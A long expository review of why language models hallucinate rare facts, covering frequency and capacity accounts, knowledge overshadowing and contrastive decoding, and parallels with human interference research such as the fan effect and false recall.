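The formula's shape comes from a simplified version of the crosstalk theory. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows as fᵇ, a power of its frequency f. They take the noise floor to be about 1/√N, the typical overlap between two random directions in a network with N effective dimensions for storing facts. The model recalls a fact if fᵇ is greater than 1/√N.

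They then assume that fact frequencies are Zipf-like, proportional to 1/kᵃ at rank k, with a at about 1.23 in the OpenAlex data. Under both assumptions, the number of recallable facts grows as N^(1/(2ab)), where N is the number of effective dimensions. With b = 1, the exponent is about 0.41, so doubling N makes about a third more facts recallable.

If N grows as a power of the model's size P, and the frequency of each fact grows as a power of the number of works on its topic S, the share of recallable facts is proportional to a power of P times a power of S. The logarithm of that share is then a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. The formula then applies the logistic function to keep the score between 0 and 1. This last step is convenient, but the theory does not require it.

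Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the formula, and they caution that the data are consistent with the sigmoid but don't rule out other curves. They can't check the three power laws separately, because the fitted coefficients combine them. The theory's reference value for the slope of recall against size is 0.41, while three of the four model families had slopes between 0.22 and 0.24. This difference is not a serious problem for the theory, because its exponents can take other values, but that flexibility also makes the slope a weak test.

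The noise floor is the least realistic part of the formula because it leaves out the number and strength of the other stored facts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 1/√N as a typical scale. The formula also leaves out how similar the competing facts are to the right one.

### How far to trust the formula

The study is observational. It did not vary the frequency of a topic while holding everything else fixed, and larger models may also have had better training data. The published uncertainties were calculated as if the 384 combinations were independent, but each model contributes 24 of them, so the true uncertainties are larger.

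The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect proxy for frequency. A topic with a million papers has more facts to learn, and its famous facts are repeated more often. Because the models could give any references on a topic, they could answer a question about climate change with its ten best-known papers, but a topic with 32 works may have no well-known papers at all. The results may also depend on the kind of fact, since every question used the same prompt to request scholarly references in English.

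Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the checking tool, and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors ran the human validation, and the team left Smith's ratings out of the reported figures. SourceVerify agreed with the human verdicts in 94.4% of cases and never accepted a fabricated reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose citation contained at least one mistake. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, it could somewhat exaggerate the effect of frequency.

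### Direct counts in open training data

Researchers can avoid proxies for a fact's frequency by using models whose training data are public. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained models on English Wikipedia after labelling the entities in every passage. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team and include indirect mentions such as "the team". Researchers can therefore count the passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question.

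The number of passages mentioning both entities predicted accuracy better than page views or the number of passages mentioning either entity alone. The largest model, with a billion parameters, answered 66% of questions correctly when the two entities often occurred together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts. All the models were trained on the same text, so differences between them reflect size. Size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues, though these models are very small by current standards.

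However, frequency did not fully determine which facts the model recalled. Gottesman and colleagues tested the model every 20,000 training steps. Between one test and the next, it learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. The wording of the passages may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, the model did slightly better on those whose passages more often named both entities instead of using a pronoun or description.

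In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that the training text mentioned more often. In the public OLMo-2 training data, for example, France is mentioned 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. When the researchers selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, this bias became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

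The experiment shows that unequal frequencies cause a bias towards common entities, at least early in training. With ordinary text, some of the bias remained at the end of training. The experiment does not show that one stored fact interfered with another, because a general preference for producing common names would have the same effect.

### A case where frequency hardly mattered

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no relation between a concept's frequency and hallucination. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models returned did not exist. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate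 of invented codes was −0.039, so rarer concepts fared only very slightly worse. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were routine abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and MCH.

This is an exception to the idea that models fail mainly on unfamiliar subjects, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they fail on rare facts. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. The fact being tested is the link between a term and its SNOMED code, and a doctor may write "MCV" thousands of times without ever writing its code. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that counts of the subject alone do not predict accuracy when the subject and answer seldom appear together.

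The measure of hallucination also counts only codes that do not exist, so it misses the errors most relevant to interference, in which a strong neighbour leads the model to give a real code for the wrong concept. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its answers were real codes that did not match the reference label, which the correlation does not cover. Some of these answers may be correct or nearly correct, because the reference labels came partly from software that the researchers' company sells. The company's product competes with language models at this task, although this matters more for the accuracy figures than for the correlation.

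Born and colleagues also found that invented codes were slightly more common for more specific concepts, which sit deeper in the catalogue's hierarchy (correlation 0.09). They suggest that the codes of general concepts appear more often in training data. If so, frequency still has some effect, but counts from hospital notes largely fail to capture it.

### Why a frequency curve cannot identify the cause

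Missing data alone can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose that facts about a topic appear in the training data at random. If each fact appears 0.1 times on average, about 10% of them appear at all. The share rises to 63% at an average of one appearance and to almost 100% at ten. Even a model that recalled every fact it had seen would therefore do much worse on rare topics. But missing data cannot explain why larger models do better than smaller ones trained on the same text, as happened with the BLOOM models and those of Gottesman and colleagues.

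Limited capacity explains both effects. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that accuracy rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variance. Li assumes that a model can store about two bits of information per parameter and fills that space with the most frequent facts. Larger models have room for rarer facts, so accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve as model size increases, and the curves for rarer tiers rise at larger sizes. The average of the seven curves is close to a straight line. This derivation does not involve interference, but it gives much the same pattern as the formula of Smith and colleagues.

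Li's result is strong partly because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours a smooth rise with model size. Still, the derivation shows that the curve can arise without interference.

Both accounts also fit the results for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In both studies, recall correlated with the total number of weights rather than the number used per token. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the total sets the noise floor, while Li takes it as a sign that the total sets the storage space.

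A third possibility is that the model never learns the rare fact properly. In their review, Badhe and colleagues list the weak training signal from rare facts as a cause separate from interference. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that continued training on new documents and found that an entity's earlier frequency best predicted whether a model learned updated facts about it. Models may also store a fact but fail to produce it, which Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *LUMOS* for entities that appear only once in the training data.

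Rewarding a model for guessing affects how often it abstains, which is probably part of why GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed opposite trends on rare entities. A curve of wrong answers against fact frequency therefore reflects both the state of the model's memory and its tendency to abstain.

More precise frequency curves would not distinguish between the explanations, because each has adjustable quantities that can change the curve's position and slope. The content of the wrong answers is more informative. For example, Head-to-Tail includes a question about who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The right answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. This wrong answer appears to come from a specific, more frequent fact, which an accuracy score would not show.

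## When a frequent fact takes the place of a rare one

Overshadowing occurs when a model asked about a rare fact gives the answer to a more frequent fact that shares part of the question. The wrong author for *Choke* looks like an example. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader, as if the question had asked only for someone famous in North Korea.

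The formal definition of overshadowing uses two sets of true statements. All the statements share some tokens, and each also has distinct tokens. The popular set has m statements with answer A, and the rare set has n statements with answer B, where m is larger than n. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared tokens with the distinct tokens of a rare statement and answers A instead of B. In the extreme case, the model's probabilities for the answer depend only on the shared tokens.

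The output is then an amalgamated answer, a false statement assembled from parts of true ones. Kim Jong Un is a real person who is famous in North Korea, but he is not a singer. This differs from an answer that mixes two real dissertation titles, because no dissertation has the resulting title.

The idea comes from an earlier paper by much the same team. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, questioned OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The team counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the data and none of female ones. A count of zero would suggest missing data rather than overshadowing, although the model also named Fei-Fei Li, so the count probably missed some mentions. The team then fine-tuned models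 on invented facts. On questions about when an event happened, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave the popular answer to 46% of rare questions when popular statements outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and to 71% at 100 to 1. (These rates are relative to how often the model recalled the popular statements correctly.)

### The overshadowing law

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so that earlier knowledge could not affect the results. They measured the relative hallucination rate R, which is the probability of answer A on a rare question divided by its probability on a popular one. They related R to three quantities:

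- P = m/n, the number of popular statements for each rare one.
- L, the length of the shared and distinct tokens together, divided by the length of the distinct tokens. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the team counts six shared tokens and one distinct token, so L is 7.
- S, the number of parameters in the model.

P ranged from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. The ten models ranged from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama with 13 billion. The team varied one quantity at a time, keeping P and L at 5 when they were not the quantity under test. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

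R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript 0 are fitted constants, so each tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points to R. The 2024 results for Llama 2 on random tokens follow this pattern well. The rate was 78.5% at 10 to 1 and 100% at 100 to 1. A straight line between these points, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, gives 87% at 25 to 1, and the measured rate was 86%. The fit is poor for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, where the same method gives 63% at 25 to 1 but the measured rate was 80%. The law must also fail at high ratios, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

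Zhang and colleagues used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict overshadowing in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, including questions about times, places, negation and logic. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the measured rate, or four percentage points for a rate of 50%. That is surprisingly close, given that in the 2024 experiments the same Llama 2 model, at the same ratio of 10 to 1, had a rate of 46% on questions about time and 79% on random tokens. Differences in L may explain part of that gap.

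The effect of P is the most important result for the interference hypothesis. Each group of fine-tuning statements contained one rare statement and between 2 and 100 popular ones, and errors increased with the number of popular statements. Missing data cannot explain the increase, because the rare fact appeared equally often at every ratio. A shortage of memory cannot explain it either, because the training sets held only a few thousand short statements and even the smallest model had 160 million parameters. The result matches the prediction that, among facts that appear equally often in training, models should make more errors on those with stronger competitors.

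### Whether larger models overshadow more

According to the third formula, overshadowing gets worse as models grow. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to compression, saying that a larger model finds general patterns more efficiently and absorbs rare statements into them. The theory of crosstalk, by contrast, predicts that wider models have less noise from unrelated facts.

The evidence for an effect of size is weaker than the formula suggests. In the 2024 results for random tokens, the average rate was 77% for the smallest Pythia model, between 78% and 79% for the next three, and 82% for the largest, which has 2.8 billion parameters. At 100 to 1, the smallest model had a higher rate (96%) than the largest (93%). Models from other families with 6 or 7 billion parameters averaged 89% to 91%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. In the 2025 fine-tuning runs, these larger models processed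 one statement per update and the Pythia models processed 16, so the larger models made 16 times as many updates over the same number of passes through the data.

Among wrong answers, the measure also counts only the popular one. A small model that gives random answers to rare questions gets a low R, while a larger model that gives the popular answer gets a high one, even if both are wrong equally often.

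Overshadowing also changes during training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained four Pythia models on similar random statements and measured the overshadowing rate after each pass through the data. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to zero. Larger models started to overshadow sooner but recovered faster. Early in training, the popular statements accounted for most of the loss, so the updates mainly improved the model's predictions of them. Once the model had learned these, the rare statements made up a larger share of the remaining loss, and the model began to recover. This resembles the theory of two facts with overlapping keys, in which the rare fact's margin falls at first and later recovers.

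These dynamics could reconcile the results. If Zhang and colleagues measured their models before recovery, the larger ones would look worse because they had entered the overshadowing stage sooner. But Zhang's team reports training the models until they converged, so this is a conjecture. Huang and colleagues also found that recovery took longer with larger datasets. They suggest that the size and variety of real training data leave many rare facts in the overshadowing stage, even though large models recover faster.

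Even without these dynamics, wider models could have less crosstalk and still overshadow rare facts. Width reduces chance overlap, but the overlap here comes from words that two questions share. If a question's key is the sum of perpendicular vectors for its tokens, scaled to length 1, then two seven-token questions that differ in one token overlap by 6/7, or about 0.86, at any width. If five such popular statements share an answer, adding their contributions gives that answer a score of 5 × 0.86 = 4.3, against 1 for the right answer, much as with a single strong neighbour. A longer shared part raises the overlap further, which agrees with the effect of L. Shared words therefore explain why extra width might not help, but they don't explain why it would do harm.

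### Recovering the rare answer with contrastive decoding

If the distinguishing word has lost most of its effect, amplifying what remains might bring back the right answer. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called CoDA, which changes how the model chooses its output and requires no further training. It masks the tokens of the question one at a time and looks for a token whose removal barely changes the predictions. It then scores each plausible answer y by

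log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without that token)

Suppose a model assigns the answer "Kim Jong Un" a probability of 0.4 when the question includes the word "singer" and 0.5 when it doesn't, and assigns a real singer's name 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio is 0.8 for Kim Jong Un and 10 for the singer, so CoDA chooses the singer.

CoDA raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the random-token questions from 21.6% to 49.5%, and Llama 2's accuracy on the questions about time from 41.4% to 65.0%. It also helped Llama 2 on two tests in which the prompt conflicts with what the model has memorised. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9% when the model had to end a proverb with an unusual word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% when it had to answer from a document with an altered fact. These two tests measure whether a model follows its prompt, so they provide little evidence about rare facts.

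The gains on the overshadowing questions suggest that the models had encoded many of the rare facts but failed to recall them. But on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, CoDA raised Llama 2's score only from 56.0% to 56.3%. If overshadowing caused a large share of ordinary factual errors, a method that reverses it should have helped more. However, CoDA may miss some cases because it masks single tokens, and a rare name often consists of several.

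### Tracing a wrong answer to words in the question

CoDA looks for the word that the model neglected. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the words that produced the wrong answer. They work with subsequences, which are tokens that occur in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s in the prompt and an answer o is

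Ψ(o, s) = log [ p(o appears, given s in the prompt) / p(o appears) ]

If an answer appears in 1% of all outputs and in 20% of those whose prompt contains the subsequence s, its association with s is log 20, or about 3. Under an independence assumption, an answer's log probability is its log probability across all outputs plus its associations with every subsequence in the prompt. A wrong answer is more likely than the right one when its total is higher.

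For example, OLMo-7B had to complete a name starting with "El" for a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo fits, but the model produced Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film and the word "never" did not cancel the association.

To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues generated 512 variants of each prompt by replacing tokens with similar ones, and searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the error. They kept only that subsequence, filled the rest of the prompt with other text and checked whether the error returned. When the subsequence contained half of the original tokens, the error returned in 46.5% of cases for Llama 70B and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. The best standard attribution methods, which score the importance of individual tokens, reached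 19.8% and 27.5%. For biographies, the category closest to questions about rare people, the rates for Sun and colleagues' method were 29% and 17%, so the trigger alone did not reproduce most of those errors.

In OLMo's public training data, the team also counted how often documents containing a trigger included the wrong answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with the rate at which the trigger reproduced the error. Many of these errors therefore reflect real associations in the training text, although a correlation does not show that those documents caused them.

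Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent different subsequences with nearly perpendicular vectors, and that its last layer can add up the subsequences' associations with each answer. In such a network, a rare question and a popular one interfere because they share some subsequences, even though the vectors of different subsequences barely overlap.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

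Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models make such errors about facts they can state correctly. One part of their benchmark, TrapQA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model is given only the two names and the description, and has to choose the right scientist.

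The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each with more and with less reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini with less reasoning to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the candidates when given the facts.

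Two further questions checked separately whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. With less reasoning, Claude answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These cases made up 61% of its errors, and the share ranged from 36% to 80% across the eight settings. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all of these errors.

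Hu and colleagues attribute them to how often associations appear in the training data, but they did not measure those frequencies. In their theory, the model produces the more frequent of two associations if the description does not change the model's relative preference between the candidates. But a model should use the description to change that preference. Because the theorem assumes that it does not, the theorem describes overshadowing more than it explains it.

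A general preference for famous people does not explain the errors either. The team scored fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, error rates were lower when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the competing associations are specific, such as one between a scientist and an award. A simpler possibility is that models store more facts about famous people, which makes those people easier to rule out.

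Fame does seem to matter in other tests. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions were right 3% of the time when they chose a very popular option and 45% of the time when they chose one of low popularity, with about the same confidence in both cases. These rates depend partly on how often the popular option was correct. When the correct choice was "none of the above", models selected it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The two results are compatible if popularity matters most when a model has no usable fact to rule out the popular option.

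### Lowering the probability of popular falsehoods

Another approach is to weaken the competing answers during training. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training text that describes brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times as often as it describes brand B's shoes as blue. A model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. The method is meant to lower the probability of such popular falsehoods before raising the probability of the truth, but the published training objective does both at once.

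The team first collects a model's most frequent answers to each type of question. For each training question, it draws five wrong answers from the top 20. It then combines ordinary next-token training on the right answer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the right answer to the wrong ones.

Training to suppress popular falsehoods raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the PopQA questions of Mallen and colleagues from 13.1% to 37.7%. Much of this gain came from teaching the model the answers, because the training used about 13,000 PopQA questions, nearly the whole set. Ordinary training on the same facts reached 30.0%, so suppressing popular falsehoods accounts for about eight points of the gain. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two methods was about ten points (48.6% against 38.5%).

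DPO without next-token training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA to 9.7%, but raised it from 20.7% to 33.8% on another set of facts from Wikidata. If popular answers were only blocking correct answers that the model had stored well, suppressing them should have helped on both sets. The test is imperfect, because DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models retain traces of the correct facts, but their Yungay example is weak evidence for this. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates. That answer had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³, and a model could produce it by copying "Yungay" from the question.

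### Overlapping keys or over-generalisation

There are two ways to read these results. According to the first, questions with shared words have overlapping keys, so the popular answer receives crosstalk. According to the second, which Zhang and colleagues favour, the model learns a general rule from imbalanced data and applies it to the exceptions. They support this reading with a bound on the model's error on new popular statements:

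error on new statements ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here C measures how flexible the model is, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and μ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's output. The bound tightens as the number of popular statements m grows, and as L grows, because μ shrinks with L. Zhang and colleagues infer that the conditions that help a model generalise from popular statements also make it overshadow rare ones. But the bound covers only popular statements, so their inference about errors on rare ones is a hypothesis.

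Their 2024 experiments provide some support. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that often improves generalisation, increased overshadowing. The overlap reading could also explain this, since separating two nearly identical keys requires large weights. The attention measurements of Huang and colleagues also fit both readings. As models recovered, some attention heads began to focus on the token that distinguishes the two questions. A model that ignores this token follows a general rule, but it also gives the two questions almost the same key.

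The design of the training sets favours over-generalisation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five invented events take place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. A model that answers "Dubai" for any event has learned a reasonable rule rather than a single frequent fact. Liu and colleagues likewise chose their popular falsehoods by question type, regardless of the subject's name. These experiments show that frequent answers can displace rare ones, but they don't show that a single well-known entity displaces an obscure one with a similar name.

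Some evidence suggests that similar names matter. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports tests with slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated 66% of these names as referring to the real figure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated 95% that way, while their answers indicated familiarity with only 5% and 20% of invented names, respectively. The matches to real figures may simply be sensible corrections of typing errors.

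An experiment could separate the two readings by keeping all frequencies fixed and changing only which names resemble each other. Suppose a model learns that 50 invented towns lie in province A and 50 in province B, with equally many statements about each, and that one rarely mentioned town lies in province C. The rare town's name resembles that of a town in A in one version and a town in B in another. If overlapping keys cause the errors, the wrong answer should switch from A to B with the resemblance, and adding statements about the similar town should make the error more common. If the model only applies a general rule, it should answer A and B about equally often in both versions. Repeating the experiment with wider models would also show whether overlap between similar names shrinks with width.

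## Interference and false recall in human memory, compared with language models

MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, traces the first experiments on interference in people to John Bergström, who in 1893 timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. When he rearranged the piles and had them sort the reshuffled deck again, they took considerably longer and often put cards where they had belonged in the first arrangement. A second deck with different words or pictures caused almost no delay, so tiredness did not explain the slowdown.

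Proactive interference occurs when earlier learning makes later learning or recall harder, while retroactive interference occurs when new learning disrupts what a person already knew.

### Forgetting and the number of earlier lists

Until the 1950s, researchers mostly studied retroactive interference. Benton Underwood shifted their attention to proactive interference in 1957 by explaining why published experiments disagreed so widely about how much people forget in a day. He gathered studies in which people tried to recall a list 24 hours after learning it, and he plotted their recall against the number of lists they had learned earlier. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned only one list recalled 70–80% of it, while those who had learned twenty earlier lists recalled about 20% of the final one. Keppel (2001), in *Benton J. Underwood*,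 gives similar figures, with people forgetting 20–25% after learning a single list and usually 75% in studies with many lists.

The studies that Underwood pooled differed in other ways too, but he and a colleague had already found the same decline in a 1950 experiment. The result also changed how psychologists interpreted the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured rapid forgetting in the 1880s by testing himself on a vast number of lists. Interference from the other lists probably caused much of this forgetting.

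Underwood thought forgetting depended most on how similar the material was to other material and how similar the situations were. This is close to the theory of crosstalk, in which harm grows with the number of stored facts and the overlap of their keys.

Later experiments suggest that much of this interference arises at recall. When people memorise several small groups of words from one category, they recall each group worse than the one before, but their recall recovers when the category changes. MacLeod describes a 1972 study by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle in which the first three groups were names of outdoor games and the last were names of indoor games. People recalled the last group better if they were told of this difference, whether beforehand or only when the test began. A hint given at the test came too late to affect storage, so people without it were failing to recall words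 that were already in memory.

Competition at recall does not explain all interference. Melton and Irwin found in 1940 that the more people practised a second list, the worse they recalled the first, but the less often they gave words from the second list by mistake. If the second list had only been competing with the first, these intrusions should have become more common. Melton and Irwin concluded that learning the second list also weakened memory of the first. This matters for research on language models because interference can damage a fact without producing a wrong answer that can be traced to the competing fact.

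### The fan effect

In 1974, the psychologist John Anderson had participants memorise 26 sentences that each placed a person in a location, such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person and place appeared in one, two or three sentences. The number of facts learned about a concept is called its fan. Participants then had to recognise the sentences they had studied and reject new pairings of the same people and places.

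Participants responded more slowly as the fan increased, which is known as the fan effect. They took about 1.11 seconds to recognise a studied sentence when the person and the place each had a fan of 1, 1.20 seconds at a fan of 2 and 1.36 seconds at a fan of 3. They took 1.20, 1.36 and 1.47 seconds, respectively, to reject a false sentence.

Interference also affects knowledge that people acquired long before the experiment. Lewis and Anderson (1976) taught participants up to four invented facts about famous figures such as Napoleon. The more invented facts participants learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm true statements about that figure.

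Anderson explained the effect with ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that runs as a computer program. Each memory i has an activation, which determines how fast a person retrieves it:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ (S − ln fanⱼ)

Bᵢ is the memory's base level, which rises with practice. The sum covers the cues in the question, here the person and the place. S is the greatest strength a link between a cue and a memory can have, and the fan of cue j reduces the strength of its link. Wⱼ is the attention cue j receives. Total attention is fixed. If it is 1 and the two cues share it equally, each Wⱼ is 0.5.

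When both fans are 1, the logarithms are zero and the activation A is B + S. When both are 2, the activation falls by 0.5 × ln 2 for each fan, or ln 2 in total. Retrieval time is proportional to e⁻ᴬ, so it doubles. More generally, retrieval time is proportional to the square root of the product of the two fans.

Fan affects only the retrieval part of the response time, because reading the sentence and pressing a key take the same time at any fan. In Anderson's data, response time rose by 0.25 seconds from fan 1 to fan 3. If retrieval time tripled, it must have risen from about 0.12 to 0.37 seconds. The formula then predicts a response time of 1.23 seconds at fan 2, close to the measured 1.20.

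### Separate mental models

Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks (1991) found that the effect depends on which concept has the high fan. People were slower when one object was in several places, but not when several objects were in the same place. Radvansky and Zacks proposed that people remember situations rather than separate facts. A ladder that is in a bank, a school and a park requires three imagined scenes, which compete when someone thinks of the ladder. A ladder, a lamp and a piano in one bank fit into a single scene, so nothing competes.

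Anderson and Lynne Reder replied in 1999 that ACT-R can produce the same asymmetry if people pay more attention to the object than to the place. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, doubling the object's fan lowers activation by 0.49, compared with 0.21 for doubling the place's fan. Later experiments supported this reply, though Radvansky challenged it for larger sets of facts. ACT-R is hard to refute with such data because researchers can adjust the weights.

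Both accounts involve competition for a cue. They differ over what competes, and therefore over whether each additional fact adds a competitor.

### Why experts are not slowed

Experts answer questions about their subject quickly, which suggests that not every additional fact slows retrieval. If every fact did, a historian who knows 400 facts about Napoleon would take √400 = 20 times as long to retrieve one of them as someone who knows only one, or about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.12, assuming the other cue in the question is linked to only one fact.

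Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) called this the paradox of interference and showed that related facts interfere much less. Their participants learned, for example, that Marty broke the bottle and that Marty did not delay the trip. A third fact, that Marty was to christen a ship, connected the other two, and additional facts of this kind barely slowed recognition.

Reder and Brian Ross offered a further explanation in 1983. If the false statements in a test are on a different theme from the studied facts, a person can answer by checking whether a statement fits the theme, without retrieving the exact sentence. The fan effect returned when the false statements were on the same theme. When participants only had to judge whether a statement was consistent with the studied facts, knowing more facts made them faster.

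Experts may therefore avoid some interference by judging whether a statement fits what they already know, but this can lead them to accept false statements that also fit. Reder and Ross's participants wrongly accepted 9% of false statements on the same theme at fan 1 and 22% at fan 4. ChatGPT's invented title for Adam Kalai's dissertation would probably pass such a check, because it names topics from his field.

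### False recall of words that were never presented

Fan experiments mostly measure delays and mistaken recognition, but in another task people produce false memories themselves. James Deese (1959) read people lists of words associated with a missing word, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" for "sleep". When recalling the lists, people added the missing word in more than 40% of attempts for some lists and never for others. The rate depended strongly on how readily the listed words call the missing word to mind.

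Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the task in 1995, and it is now known as the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task. Their participants falsely recalled the missing word for 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. On later recognition tests, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard. The lists differ greatly in their effect. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* that the most effective ones misled at least 60% of people.

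One explanation is that each listed word activates "sleep" a little and the activation adds up. Crosstalk from several stored facts can add up in the same way. Another explanation is that people remember the gist of a list better than its exact words and accept whatever matches it. Researchers studying overshadowing face much the same choice between two explanations, overlapping keys and a general rule that the model has learned.

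Participants in this task know what "sleep" means, and their only error is to remember it as a word from the list. A model that invents a birthplace makes a false claim about the world, so the two errors are similar in how they arise.

### Language models given the same tests

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 lists of facts in its prompt and then asked which facts had been on the list. With 32 facts about people and places, its accuracy was 99.1% at fan 1 and 91.5% at fan 2. Two small open models, from the Mistral and Llama families, showed a similar drop.

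A larger experiment used invented names for objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. In each of five runs, the model studied 980 pairs and then judged these and 980 new pairings of the same names. It recognised 97.0% of the studied pairs at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20. But it wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new pairings at fan 1 and 52.5% at fan 20.

This result conflicts with ACT-R, in which a higher fan should weaken the memory of studied pairs. Cao and colleagues measured the strength of the model's judgments by the log odds it gave to "old" against "new". As fan increased, the average rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs and from −4.7 to about zero, where the model is undecided, for new pairings.

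Global matching theories fit better. In these theories, a pair's familiarity is the sum of its similarities to everything in memory. Suppose a studied fact contributes 1 if it matches the whole pair and 0.125 if it matches only half. At fan 1, a studied pair scores 1. A new pairing scores 0.25, because one studied fact shares its object and another shares its location. At fan 20, 20 studied facts share each half of a new pairing, so it scores 40 × 0.125 = 5, while a studied pair scores 1 + 38 × 0.125 = 5.75. Both scores rise, so many new pairings at fan 20 would pass a fixed threshold that separated new from studied pairs at fan 1.

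The sum works much like crosstalk. But an object with a fan of 20 is also mentioned in 20 facts, so the experiment can't separate competition between facts from simple familiarity with the names. (Familiarity with a name may also make a model less willing to say that it doesn't know.)

The result at the highest fan is hard to interpret. At that level, the model studied all 400 possible pairs of the twenty objects and twenty locations, so the false pairs can't have been ordinary recombinations. However, false alarms began to rise at fan 3, where most possible pairs were unstudied.

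A question's position in the test had a larger effect than fan. The model answered all 1,960 questions of a run in one conversation, and false alarms rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280. Cao and colleagues mixed the fan levels at random, so position doesn't explain the fan effect. But the rise in false alarms shows that the growing prompt also made new pairings look familiar to the model.

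When Cao and colleagues presented one of the 32 facts up to five times, GPT-4.1 recognised the others about as well as before. Under the strong neighbour theory, recognition of the others might have worsened, although repeating a single fact is a weak test of that theory. In people, strengthening some items also doesn't impair recognition of the others, but it does make them harder to retrieve in free recall. Answering a question as a chatbot is closer to free recall, so recognition tests may miss the kind of interference that matters most for confabulation.

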